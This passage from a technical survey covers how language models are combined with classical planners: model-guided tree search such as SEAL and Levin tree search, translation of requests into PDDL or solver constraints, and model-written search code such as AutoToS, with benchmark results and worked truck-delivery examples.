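| Limiting depth | every plan is longer than the limit | the program raises the limit after each failure |
| Recognising repeats | the search goes round in a loop | code compares the states' facts |

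The first two repairs make the search sound if the simulator and the goal test agree with the domain model. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, Tree of Interaction, in which the language model proposes actions and rates states, and a simulator computes what each action does. The search is still incomplete because the program tries only the actions the model proposes and keeps only the best few states.

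Lin and colleagues designed SEAL-C to close that gap. If M(s) is the list of successors that the model proposes for state s, and D(s) is the full set that code can generate, SEAL-C explores them in the order

M(s), then D(s) \ M(s).

In the truck problem, if the model proposes only driving away, the program puts loading second instead of leaving it out. The model also ranks the states within each group.

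With all these repairs in place, bad advice from the model slows the search but can't make it miss a plan. On a finite problem, the search will eventually reach every state that it can't rule out as a repeat, even if the model ranks them in the worst possible order. Optimality is harder to restore because it usually requires an admissible heuristic. Sharon found no surveyed system that computed its heuristic from an explicit description of the domain. ToolChain\* runs A\*, but it estimates the remaining distance from stored plans and a language model's guess, so its plans aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

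Lin and colleagues also tested SEAL, an earlier version in which the model can still rule out states. The beam-search figures are averages over three language models.

| Method | Make-24: solved | States visited | Blocksworld: solved | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search, no model | 100% | 1,623 | 100% | 18,532 |
| Breadth-first search, no model | 100% | 3,429 | 100% | 96,759 |
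| Beam search with a model | 54% | 95 | 0% | 64 |
| SEAL with GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 40 | 100% | 161 |
| SEAL with GPT-4o | 99% | 66 | 100% | 81 |

SEAL's search is incomplete, so it can fail to find a solution that exists. With GPT-4o, it failed on one make-24 puzzle in 100. SEAL-C, tested with GPT-4o-mini, solved every problem at every level of difficulty.

The large reduction in states doesn't mean that the search is faster. SEAL may call the model several times for one state to attempt a direct solution, judge whether the state is worth pursuing, and rank it. Ordinary code can work through 1,623 make-24 states in well under a second, which is often less time than a single call to a large model takes.

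### Levin tree search

A search can make fewer model calls by not asking the model to rate thoughts. A language model already assigns a probability to each thought it generates, and Levin tree search, an algorithm from 2018, can use these probabilities to choose where to search next. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2025) adapts the algorithm to trees of thoughts.

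For a state s, let g(s) be the number of thoughts that lead to it and π(s) the product of their probabilities. The search always expands the state with the lowest g(s)/π(s). It stops at the first terminal state, which is one where the model has written an end marker or reached the depth limit.

Suppose that on the truck problem the model prefers the wrong first action, giving "drive" a probability of 0.6 and "load" 0.4. After "load", it gives each correct next step, including the end marker, a probability of 0.9. After "drive", it gives 0.5 each to driving back and to unloading, which isn't applicable. The search expands the initial state and then these:

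| Thoughts so far | g | π | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| load | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| load, drive | 2 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| drive, drive back | 2 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| drive, unload | 2 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| load, drive, unload | 3 | 0.324 | 9.3 |
| load, drive, unload, end | 4 | 0.2916 | 13.7 |

A purely greedy search would have followed "drive" first and stayed in its subtree. Levin tree search switches to "load" after one expansion because the continuations of "drive" have higher evaluation values. It reaches the end of the valid plan after seven expansions, provided that all the other continuations have values above 13.7.

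The algorithm comes with a bound. If H′ is the set of terminal states in the tree, the number of expansions N before the search reaches one of them satisfies

N ≤ min g(s)/π(s), taken over all s in H′.

Here the minimum is 13.7, so the search needs at most 13 expansions. If it samples up to three thoughts per expansion, it generates at most 41 thoughts.

To see why the bound holds, let c be the smallest value of g/π among the terminal states. Every state that the search expands before the terminal state with this value has g/π at most c, so its g is at most cπ. Each expanded state after the first lies on a path to some leaf of the expanded tree, so the number of these states is at most the total length of all such paths. That total is at most c times the sum of the leaves' probabilities. The leaves are mutually exclusive continuations, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the total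 is at most c.

The original theorem covers the full tree of possible thoughts. Pendurkar and Sharon had to restate it for the smaller tree that the program samples, because that tree may not contain the best path. If the program draws three thoughts at the start, each with a 0.4 probability of being "load", there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that none of them is. The tree then lacks the valid plan, and the bound describes only how quickly the search will reach some other ending.

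The bound applies to any terminal state, whether or not its plan is valid. Suppose the model wrote the end marker after "drive, unload" with a probability of 0.8. The bound would improve from 13.7 to 3/0.24 = 12.5, but the search would return this invalid plan before the valid one. A developer who wants soundness has to check the returned plan and continue the search if it fails.

The bound grows too quickly to be useful for long plans. If every correct thought has a probability of 0.9, the bound is 164 expansions for a sequence of 20 thoughts and about 3.8 million for a sequence of 100.

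Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with a depth-first search guided by the model's ratings, using four small open models. They set the budget so that depth-first search could always finish, and Levin tree search was at least as accurate in every setting. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it solved 33% of two-step Blocksworld problems, compared with 20% for depth-first search, and 6.5% of twelve-step problems, compared with none. On a set of logic problems, it scored 70% against 49%. Even so, the low Blocksworld scores show that a better search order helps little when the model's proposals are poor.

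### Pruning by novelty

Classical planners can also shrink a search by measuring how novel each state is. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together in it but were not in any earlier state. Width-based search drops every state whose novelty exceeds a limit k, and a problem's width is the smallest k at which breadth-first search with this pruning still solves it. The running time grows roughly as |F|ᵏ, where |F| is the number of facts, so problems of low width are easy.

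The truck problem has width 2. With k = 1, the search keeps (Paris, aboard), because the package has never been aboard before, and (London, Paris), because the truck has never been in London before. It drops (London, aboard), because both of its facts have already appeared in earlier states, so it finds no plan. With k = 2, it keeps that state because the two facts have never appeared together. A classical planner can raise k after each failure until the search drops only repeated states, which restores completeness.

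Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, asked whether the same idea could reduce the computation Tree of Thoughts needs. They first calculated the width of make-24 puzzles without using a language model. The widths averaged 1.74 and none exceeded 3, so the puzzles are much easier than their search trees suggest, at an average of 3,698 states. A width-based search could prune 88% of those states on average. The calculation does not show that a language model can identify which states to prune.

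In their own system, the language model receives the list of earlier states and answers yes or no to whether a new state is novel. On 50 Blocksworld problems, using depth-first search and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, pruning cut average token use from 330,000 to 18,000, but the number of problems solved fell from 47 to 42. In logistics, token use fell from 69,000 to 9,000 and the number solved rose from 47 to 48. Without the reasoning mode, pruning sometimes made the results worse. In one Blocksworld setting, token use rose from 438,000 to over a million and the system solved two fewer problems.

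A separate test suggests that the savings came mostly from detecting duplicate states. In its reasoning mode, the model made the right decision on all 50 ordinary cases, most of which involved repeated states. When Hamm and Ajanovic removed the repeats and left only new states that width-based search would prune because their novelty exceeded k, the model was right on at most one of 50. Code can detect duplicates without error if it has the states as lists of facts. Removing true duplicates preserves completeness, but a wrong answer from the model can delete the only path to the goal, and the search can't recover that path by raising k, as width-based search can.

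### What the extra calls buy

Classical planning usually treats the resources needed to expand a state as negligible. With a language model, each expansion uses tokens, time and sometimes tool calls (*Toward Efficient Agents*, 2026). In the make-24 experiment, where an answer is three lines long, keeping five states for three rounds requires up to 11 requests for proposals. If each request produced eight candidates, the model would also have to make 264 ratings. *Thought of Search* avoids these calls by having the model write the successor function and goal test as code.

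More calls don't always improve accuracy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared several methods on 600 Blocksworld problems, allowing each up to 20 simulator queries per problem. This cap suits robotics, where a query may involve a slow physical calculation.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens | Solved within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 39.6 | 32,000 | 29% |
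| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 28.3 | 23,000 | 37% |
| One action at a time, with feedback | 13.7 | 51,000 | 52% |
| Whole plans, with feedback | 5.7 | 38,000 | 78% |
| Best classical planner tested | 0 | 0 | 63% |

Proposing whole plans and revising them after feedback, much like the LLM-Modulo loop, solved about twice as many problems as tree search with a fifth of the calls or fewer. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the difference to the whole-plan method's prompt, which includes what earlier attempts revealed, while the tree searches rate states without that information. Including this history also makes the whole-plan method use slightly more tokens than tree search. The classical planner's 63% reflects the cap, since Fast Downward had no trouble with Blocksworld problems of this kind when the number of states it could examine was not limited.

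The same pattern appears outside planning. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) measured accuracy and token use on school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A single chain of reasoning scored 77% with about 170 tokens. A majority vote among 32 chains scored 87% with 5,200 tokens, Tree of Thoughts 83% with 10,800, and RAP 86% with 18,600. The paper's own search method reached 93% with 12,400 tokens, but that method also trains the model for the task. A search can therefore be worth the extra tokens, but a fair comparison should include sampling more answers.

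Some of the accuracy may come from memory. Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a public website, and *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) reports Valmeekam and colleagues' argument that models do well on many language reasoning tasks because their training text probably contains the solutions. The evidence for make-24 is indirect. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised complete answers, because its single attempts succeeded only 4% of the time. But it could have remembered useful fragments, such as the fact that 4 and 6 make 24, and its ratings depend on recognising such combinations. Beam search's drop from 54% on make-24 to zero on Blocksworld fits this explanation, but Blocksworld plans are also longer, which could account for the drop. Puzzles with a less familiar target than 24 would be a better test.

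Newer models have also reduced the need for an outside search on these small problems. GPT-5 solved every Blocksworld problem in Hamm and Ajanovic's baseline test without an outside search. DeepSeek-R1 solved 17 of 20 make-24 puzzles by trying possibilities in its own reasoning text.

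## Having the model write the problem for a planner or solver

The model can translate the user's request into a formal problem and leave the search to a classical planner or constraint solver. Unlike in a tree search, the model then doesn't influence which states the program explores. The search is as sound and complete as the solver, but only for the problem that the model wrote. If the model mistranslates the request, the resulting plan can pass every formal check and still fail in use.

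### From a request to a plan

Suppose a user writes, "My truck and a package are in Paris, and there's a road to London. Get the package to London." LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for handling such requests. Someone has already written the domain file, and the model writes only the problem file. The usual steps are:

1. The model reads the request, often with an example of another request and its problem file.
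2. It writes a problem file with the objects, the initial state and the goal.
3. A parser checks the syntax and confirms that the file uses only facts and objects that exist.
4. A planner searches for a plan.
5. The system puts the plan back into ordinary language.

Later systems send any error from the parser or planner back to the model for another attempt, much as the LLM-Modulo loop sends back VAL's reports. Saraiva and Kirste report in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* that, with GPT-4 and worked examples in the prompt, LLM+P's files led to valid plans for 90% of Blocksworld problems and 85% to 95% of problems in two other domains.

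The main advantage is that the model's task no longer grows with the length of the plan. A problem file for the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi needs a few hundred facts, while the plan has over a million moves. The model can still make mistakes, but how many it makes depends on how much it has to describe.

Converting the plan back can also introduce errors. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each plan in the format that a simulator expects. Of the plans from correct PDDL files, 98.1% still worked after this conversion. If the domain file is fixed, a few lines of ordinary code can convert the plans without these errors.

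### What the model has to write

Some systems also have the model write the domain file. An early method by Guan and colleagues (2023), as described by Katz and colleagues, gives the model a detailed description of the task and an initially empty list of predicates. For each action, the model proposes parameters, preconditions and effects, adding predicates to the list as needed. A validator and a person then point out mistakes. NL2Plan, by Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), starts from a much shorter description and builds both files in a fixed series of steps without requiring a person. L2P, an open-source Python library, reimplements several such methods so that developers can compare them.

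The domain file is harder to write because requests leave most of it unstated. For example, someone asking for a delivery is unlikely to explain that a truck can unload only what it is carrying. A file that resembles a correct domain file may also not run. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that, on 103 domains described in prose, files a model wrote directly scored 82.8% for similarity to the reference but only 45.5% for executability. An error in the domain file can affect every problem that uses it, but an expert can review the file once and reuse it.

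Drafting several versions helps only if they differ where a single draft would be wrong. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) generate many candidates for each action, to cover different readings of an ambiguous description, and use a program that compares meanings to filter and rank them. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, drew three problem files per request from two Anthropic models. Choosing among them raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7%, and even choosing perfectly would have raised it only to 71.9%, because a model tends to misread the same request in the same way each time.

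Saraiva and Kirste instead had the model declare objects, initial facts and goals through calls to Unified Planning, a Python library that stores the current problem and checks each addition. If the model tried to declare that a package is "in" Paris, the library would reject this, because in the truck domain "in" takes a package and a truck. They tested the method on 2,550 problems from three domains, with the domain model given. Writing the whole file as text produced errors in 7.1% of problems for Qwen 3.5 and 5.5% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. With the library, the error rates fell to 0.2% and 0.6%, and neither rose noticeably as the problems grew. The requests followed templates, so ordinary users' requests would probably cause more errors. The library can't detect a well-formed but false fact, such as a package that starts in the wrong city.

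Instead of PDDL, the model can write constraints for a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for variable values that satisfy every constraint. This suits a problem with a fixed shape, such as a five-day trip to two cities, where the unknowns are dates, flights and hotels. For the truck problem, the developer would first have to choose a number of steps. With two steps, the solver would correctly report that no solution exists, even though a three-step plan exists. The system would have to keep raising the limit, as Graphplan does. PDDL is usually more convenient when nobody knows how long the plan will be.

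### A valid plan for the wrong problem

Suppose the model writes the truck domain and leaves one precondition out of "unload", the one that requires the package to be in the truck:

```
(:action unload
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (at ?t ?c)
  :effect (and (not (in ?p ?t)) (at ?p ?c)))
```

An optimal planner now returns "drive to London, unload", because this plan is one step shorter than the real solution. VAL checks the plan against the same file and accepts it, because the truck is in London before the unloading and the package is in London after it. In reality, the truck arrives empty. The planner and VAL both worked correctly, and the proof that breadth-first search is sound still holds for this file.

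A satisficing planner might have returned "load, drive to London, unload", which is also valid in the faulty file. The delivery would then have succeeded, and the mistake would have remained until another problem exposed it. Some errors do go unnoticed this way. Of the 21 inaccurate files that Saraiva and Kirste's two models produced with the library, only 14 led to invalid plans.

How an error affects the guarantees depends on whether it loosens or tightens the problem. A missing precondition or goal fact loosens it. Every plan that worked in the intended problem still works, so a complete planner will still find a plan whenever the intended problem has one, but that plan may not work in the intended problem. The system is therefore still complete for the intended problem but no longer sound.

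An extra precondition or goal fact makes the problem stricter. Any plan the planner returns still works in the intended problem, but the planner may report that no plan exists when there is one. Errors in the initial state or in an action's effects can cause both kinds of failure. A file that is too loose is more dangerous in practice because it produces a plan that looks finished, while one that is too strict often leaves the user with no plan and a reason to investigate.

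Some of what people want may be impossible to state formally. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes this point about TLA+, a language for checking software designs. Nobody can prove that an app recognises birds without a formal definition of a bird. A travel planner has the same difficulty with a request for a relaxing holiday. A solver can enforce "no flights before nine" once somebody decides that a relaxing holiday includes this, but it can't confirm that the decision was right.

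### How often translations are wrong

The standard test of translation is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 145,918 requests paired with problem files. *Planetarium* gives the model the domain file and checks whether the problem file it writes parses, has a solution, and describes the same problem as the reference. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the reference problem.

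Two files can describe the same problem even if they use different names or list different facts. If a Blocksworld problem has three blocks and the goal puts A on B and B on C, then C must be on the table, even if the file doesn't list that fact. Planetarium's program adds such implied facts to both goals, then searches for a way to pair the objects in the two files that makes the problems identical. Zuo and colleagues proved that this test is exact, but it needs special code for each domain and covers only three domains.

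Misunderstanding only partly explains GPT-4o's low score. Many of its errors came from adding object types to domains that had none, probably because published versions of those domains often include them. Vaccarino and colleagues also found that the benchmark's request contradicted its reference in half of the 6,172 problems about robots painting floor tiles. The request placed each robot at a tile named after the robot, and reversed every statement about which tile was above or to the right of another. A model that translated the request faithfully scored zero on these problems, which make up 19% of the test set, so even a perfect translator could score only about 81%.

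Newer models make far fewer mistakes on this test. In a sample of 300 problems, the request agreed with the reference in 242, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 translated 239 of those 242 correctly on the first attempt. Across all 300 problems, the smaller Haiku 4.5 was right on 58% and the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B on only 15%.

Benchmarks with short, regular requests may now be too easy for the best models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also tests PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations. The system accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain, has a solution that VAL approves, and passes review by a language model. The model gets up to three attempts at writing the file. The results below are for 60 problems of each kind, with no example in the prompt.

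| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: same problem as reference | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: same facts as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

The last column uses a stricter test than the Planetarium columns. A file passes only if its facts, goal and quantity to optimise match the reference, apart from object names, so the test also rejects files that express the right problem differently. On the Planetarium problems, where Rosa and colleagues could apply both tests, all of Opus 4.7's files were equivalent to the reference but only 77% passed the stricter test. The true error rate on PDDL 2.1 is therefore probably well below 75%. It may still be substantial, because some files lacked numerical values or instructions about what to minimise, and the acceptance checks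 don't reliably detect those errors.

### Which checks catch which errors

Different mistakes in the truck files would show up in different ways.

| Mistake | What happens | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state uses "located-in", which the domain lacks | the parser rejects the file | a check of syntax and vocabulary |
| The road facts are missing | the planner proves that no plan exists | a check of which facts are reachable |
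| The goal puts the package in Paris | the planner returns an empty plan | a warning about very short plans |
| The request mentions two packages and the file has one | the plan delivers one package | a comparison of the numbers in the request and the file |
| "Unload" lacks its precondition | the plan skips the loading | a test plan that VAL should reject |
| The file has a road that doesn't exist | the plan looks normal | a comparison with the real roads |

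The reachability check ignores every effect that makes a fact false and lists all the facts that could ever become true. Without the road facts, the list includes neither the truck nor the package being in London, so the goal is impossible. The missing fact that would let the truck leave Paris gives the model something specific to fix.

Detecting a missing precondition requires other methods. Katz and colleagues note that most systems use VAL only to check syntax and rarely look for deeper errors of this kind. They suggest using invariants, which are facts that must hold in every state, and landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. Both would catch the error here. After "drive to London, unload", the faulty file leaves the package in Paris as well as in London, which breaks the invariant that a package is in one place. The file also allows a delivery in which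 the package is never in the truck, which should be a landmark.

The developer can also keep a few test plans known to be valid or invalid. The domain is too strict if VAL rejects "load, drive to London, unload", and too loose if it accepts "drive to London, unload". Testing only valid plans would miss the faulty precondition, since a looser file accepts all of them. These checks work because their content comes from outside the file under test.

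Asking a language model to act as a critic and compare the file with the request is easier, but the evidence that this works is poor. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with the critic on only 13. It had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Wrong rejections also do harm, because the system then has the model repair a file that was already faithful. In one set of domains, repair with GPT-4.1-mini raised the share of accepted files from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

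Vaccarino and colleagues measured this damage by comparing self-review by the model with DRAGO, a system that looks for errors using fixed rules and solver checks, including the reachability and counting checks in the table. DRAGO keeps a repair only if it reduces the number of serious errors found. It also rejects any repair that removes goal facts, since removing them can make a plan easier to find. Across 2,400 attempts at planning problems, self-review corrected 159 files and broke 254, while DRAGO corrected 104 and broke 12.

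DRAGO's rules usually can't detect that the model has omitted a condition if the file still runs normally. The evaluation supplied a correct domain file, so it didn't test DRAGO on errors like the one in "unload".

### Agents that write and repair PDDL

PDDLCoder, Laule and colleagues' system, works on both PDDL files the way a programming agent works on code. The model can create and edit the files, run a syntax check, call a planner and request a review of the plan, in any order, for up to 50 rounds. The reviewer is another language model prompt that includes the request and the plan but not the PDDL, so assumptions in the PDDL can't directly influence the review.

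The researchers ran the final plans in simulators that the system could not access while it was writing. The simulators apply the correct preconditions, so this test exposes files whose preconditions are too loose. It covered 106 problems from four domains, one of them newly invented, and every system used DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| System | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in simulator | Plan worked |
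|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL, which selects from several candidates | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| The model writes the plan directly | – | – | 27 | 79 |

For NL2Plan, the planner found 67 plans, 19 of which (28%) failed in the simulator. For PDDLCoder, 9 of 104 plans failed, and for the version without a reviewer, 28 of 101 failed. Each of these plans was valid for the PDDL that produced it, apart from any errors introduced when converting the plan for the simulator.

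The reviewer helped most in the new domain, where a robot arm sorts rings on pegs. The request doesn't mention that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it, and the model often left this rule out of the domain file. PDDLCoder solved 93% of these problems with the reviewer and 40% without it. The language-model critic did much better here than in Rosa and colleagues' audit. Its task may be easier, since it looks for physically impossible steps in a plan instead of comparing a request with a formal file. The result also depends on the model. When the system used Gemma 4 31B, 31 of its 96 plans failed in the simulator.

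Translation didn't always beat direct planning. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 79 problems by writing plans itself, far more than through NL2Plan. But direct planning produced no working plans for problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest. Laule and colleagues ran each system only once per problem, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of such systems by training the part that decides what to do next. It starts from a framework in which a large model repeatedly chooses among specialised repair agents, such as one that fixes syntax and one that adds missing initial facts. It replaces the large model with HALO, which combines three fixed rules with a trained 8-billion-parameter model that chooses one of 21 agents by outputting its number. The training examples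 come from GPT-5-mini runs that ended in a valid plan.

HALO succeeded on 95% of the PlanBench problems and 89% of those in Google's Natural Plan, compared with 92% and 52% for GPT-5-mini in the same role. Choosing the agents cost about $0.004 per task instead of roughly $0.20, not counting the cost of running them. However, Mangannavar and colleagues count a run as successful if the plan is valid for the PDDL that the system wrote, so the two-step truck plan would count as a success. These percentages therefore measure how often the system reaches a verified plan, and can't be compared with PDDLCoder's results in the simulator.

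Training on the same signal could reinforce loose translations, because a run that drops a difficult condition is more likely to end in a valid plan. Mangannavar and colleagues also had a language model screen the training runs for quality, which may remove some of the loose translations. The risk also applies to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), in which a 7-billion-parameter model learns to write, score and repair PDDL from solver feedback, without human-written examples. Such feedback works well for teaching a model to write files that run, but it does not penalize loose translations.

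### Travel planning with a constraint solver

The travel-planning benchmark mentioned earlier shows how much a solver can help when the model translates the problem well. A plan passes only if it meets all of the benchmark's constraints, including those on budget, transport and accommodation. The benchmark checks plans independently of the model's code, so a plan can fail if the model forgot a constraint.

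In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 turns a request into a list of steps in English and then turns each step into Python code. The code looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and passes the constraints to the solver Z3. For a five-day trip to two cities, the code creates a variable for the day of each of the three journeys, sets the first to day 0 and the last to day 4, and requires the second to fall in between. If GPT-4 wrote day 5 instead of day 4, the solver would return a six-day trip that satisfied every constraint in the code.

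| System | Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| Model alone, with all travel data supplied | o1-preview | 10% |
| LLM-Modulo loop | GPT-4 Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo loop | o1-preview | 65% |
| Constraint solver | GPT-4 | 93.9% |

The solver system scored 93.9% on the 1,000 test requests and 93.3% on a separate set of 180. GPT-4 with a solver thus did much better than the stronger o1-preview did in a loop with critics. The prompts partly explain this result, because the researchers wrote three worked examples with code for almost every kind of step that the benchmark requires. But with the same prompts, the system also found optimal solutions to 89% of problems in four new domains, including warehouse work and the travelling salesman problem.

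When a request is impossible, Z3 identifies the constraints that conflict, and the model suggests a change, such as a higher budget or another destination. This process produced a workable trip in an average of 82% of cases in one set of impossible requests and 92% in another.

Hao and colleagues state that their method is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. The guarantee holds only if the code expresses the request correctly and the solver has enough time. They stopped the solver after 30 minutes per request, and about 6% of the test requests ended without a passing plan.

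### Does translation waste the model?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models have more to offer than translation, because they have absorbed a great deal of rough knowledge about how people get things done. A system that uses a model only as a translator makes little use of this knowledge. It can also handle only problems that the solver's language can express and that the solver can finish.

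Some tasks can't be fully specified before they begin. Katz and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send a payment to all of a user's friends. Classical PDDL needs a fixed list of objects, but the assistant may not know who the friends are until it has looked them up. Whether a payment is possible may also depend on the payment service's reply, which can't be written into the PDDL file in advance. Mangannavar and colleagues report that HALO has no useful repair for problems with numerical quantities, and that a better choice of repair agent doesn't help when the planner runs out of time.

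The charge of waste is strongest against LLM+P, where the model writes only the problem file. A model that also writes the domain has to supply what the request leaves out, such as the rule about stacked rings, and this draws on the kind of everyday knowledge that Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind. The LLM-Modulo loop is also vulnerable to faulty files. VAL needs a domain file to check a plan, and if "unload" lacks its precondition, the loop will approve the two-step delivery too. Translation adds a search that doesn't depend on the model's proposals, so it can find plans that the model would never have suggested.

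A developer can try translation first and fall back on the loop. If the planner times out on the PDDL files, the model can propose plans for VAL to check against the same files. This may find a plan that the planner missed, but any mistake in the files remains.

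## Having the model write the search code, heuristic or policy

Translating requests into PDDL still takes at least one model call for every new problem. A developer can instead ask the model once for a program that covers a family of problems, such as all make-24 puzzles or all deliveries by truck, and run that program without the model. The program may be the successor function and goal test for a search, a heuristic that guides the search, or a policy that produces plans without searching. The guarantees then depend on fixed code, which people can read, test and perhaps prove correct before they use it.

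### From every step to once per family

Katz and colleagues argued for this approach in *Thought of Search* by counting the model calls that other methods make. RAP, the Monte Carlo search described earlier, can make up to T × b × L calls per problem, where T is the number of playouts, b the number of successors per state and L the length of a playout. Tree of Thoughts makes about 100 calls per make-24 puzzle, so solving all 1,362 puzzles in the collection would take about 136,000 calls.

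Thought of Search has GPT-4 write two Python functions, a successor function and a goal test, and a person who can judge the code points out any mistakes. For make-24 puzzles, GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 attempts at the successor function and one at the goal test. Breadth-first search with these functions solved all 1,362 puzzles in 1.9 to 6.8 seconds, depending on the version of the code, compared with about 7 seconds for a single call to GPT-4.

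The search can be exhaustive because the puzzles are small. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give six results (a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a), so there are at most 36 states after one step. The three numbers left in each state form three pairs, which gives at most 36 × 18 = 648 states after two steps and 648 × 6 = 3,888 after three. Including the starting state, the total is at most 4,573. Tree of Thoughts kept only five states per round because every extra state meant more model calls. A search that generates states with code doesn't need those calls, so it can keep every state.

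### Four ways for the code to be wrong

Breadth-first search is sound and complete if its two functions are correct. Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) define correctness for each function in *Automating Thought of Search*. Let succ(s) be the set of pairs of actions and resulting states that the code lists for state s, and let R(s) = {(a, f(a, s)) : a ∈ A(s)} be the set it should list.

- The successor function is sound if succ(s) ⊆ R(s) for every state, so that everything it lists is legal.
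- The successor function is complete if succ(s) ⊇ R(s) for every state, so that it leaves nothing out.
- The goal test is sound if it rejects every state that is not a goal.
- The goal test is complete if it accepts every state that is a goal.

In the truck problem, each kind of error has a different effect on the search.

| Error | Example | What breadth-first search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound successor function | "unload" can put the package in any city | "load, unload in London", which is invalid |
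| Incomplete successor function | the code never lists "load" | a false report that no plan exists |
| Unsound goal test | it accepts a package that is still in the truck in London | "load, drive to London", which is unfinished |
| Incomplete goal test | it also requires the truck to be back in Paris | a valid plan with four steps instead of three |

VAL would reject both bad plans, but it can't detect the error when the search wrongly reports that no plan exists, because there is no plan to check.

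An incomplete successor function doesn't always make the search incomplete. Katz and colleagues print GPT-4 code for make-24 puzzles that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it never produces a negative result. The code is incomplete by the definition above because it omits legal steps such as 4 − 6 = −2, but no puzzle becomes unsolvable. For any two numbers x and y, the absolute values of x + y and x − y are each either |x| + |y| or the difference between |x| and |y|. The absolute value of a product or quotient is the product or quotient of the absolute values. So any solution that passes through negative numbers has a counterpart that avoids them and also ends at 24.

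A more serious fault is that the printed goal test checks whether the last number equals exactly 24, although Python rounds most fractions slightly. The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which Python evaluates as 23.99999999999999. The goal test rejects this state, and the search wrongly reports that the puzzle has no solution. Katz and colleagues tested five versions of the code, and each left exactly one of the 1,362 puzzles unsolved. They counted that puzzle as unsolvable, but it may have been the one with 3, 3, 8 and 8.

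### AutoToS on the Game of 24

AutoToS, the system that Cao and colleagues built, replaces the person who comments on the code with tests that somebody writes in advance. On the Game of 24, it works as follows:

1. The model writes both functions.
2. The program runs the goal test on states with known answers. The function should accept [24] and reject [], [3], [24, 1], [1, 6, 4] and [1, 1, 4, 6]. If it accepts [24, 1], where one number is still unused, the program names that state and asks the model to explain the mistake and fix it.
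3. The program runs breadth-first search on a few sample puzzles, with extra checks. It stops any function call that takes more than a second, checks that the successor function leaves its input unchanged, and applies a partial soundness test: every step must leave one number fewer.
4. The program compares the successor function's output with known successors. For [1, 1, 4, 6], these include [1, 4, 7] and [−5, 1, 4]. The model receives a list of any that are missing.

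A failed goal test sends the process back to step 2, and a failed successor test sends it back to step 3. The partial soundness test is crude but useful. For example, when some generated code added 1 and 4 in [1, 1, 4, 6], it found the leftover numbers by removing every 1 and 4. This removed the second 1 too and produced [6, 5], which is two numbers shorter than the original list instead of one.

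Step 4 would reject the GPT-4 code from Thought of Search, because that code never produces −5. AutoToS therefore requires more of the successor function than the search needs. This is probably sensible, because few developers would work out that the missing states don't matter.

### Accuracy and cost

Cao and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on five kinds of problem: the Game of 24, Blocksworld, small crosswords, Sokoban and PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions. They ran each model five times on each kind of problem, with at most ten model calls per function. They left out three other models that had performed poorly, so the results are for fairly capable models. A solution had to pass a validator and, in Blocksworld and Sokoban, also had to be as short as possible.

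The table averages results across the five models with the partial soundness test switched on. Each accuracy column covers only the runs that reached that stage. The last column gives the lowest and highest average number of calls among the models.

| Problem | First code | After soundness tests | After completeness tests | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 65% | 83% | 100% | 3.4–8.8 |
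| Blocksworld | 31% | 74% | 90% | 2.0–10.0 |
| Crosswords | 45% | 72% | 100% | 4.0–9.6 |
| Sokoban | 34% | 64% | 88% | 2.2–8.2 |
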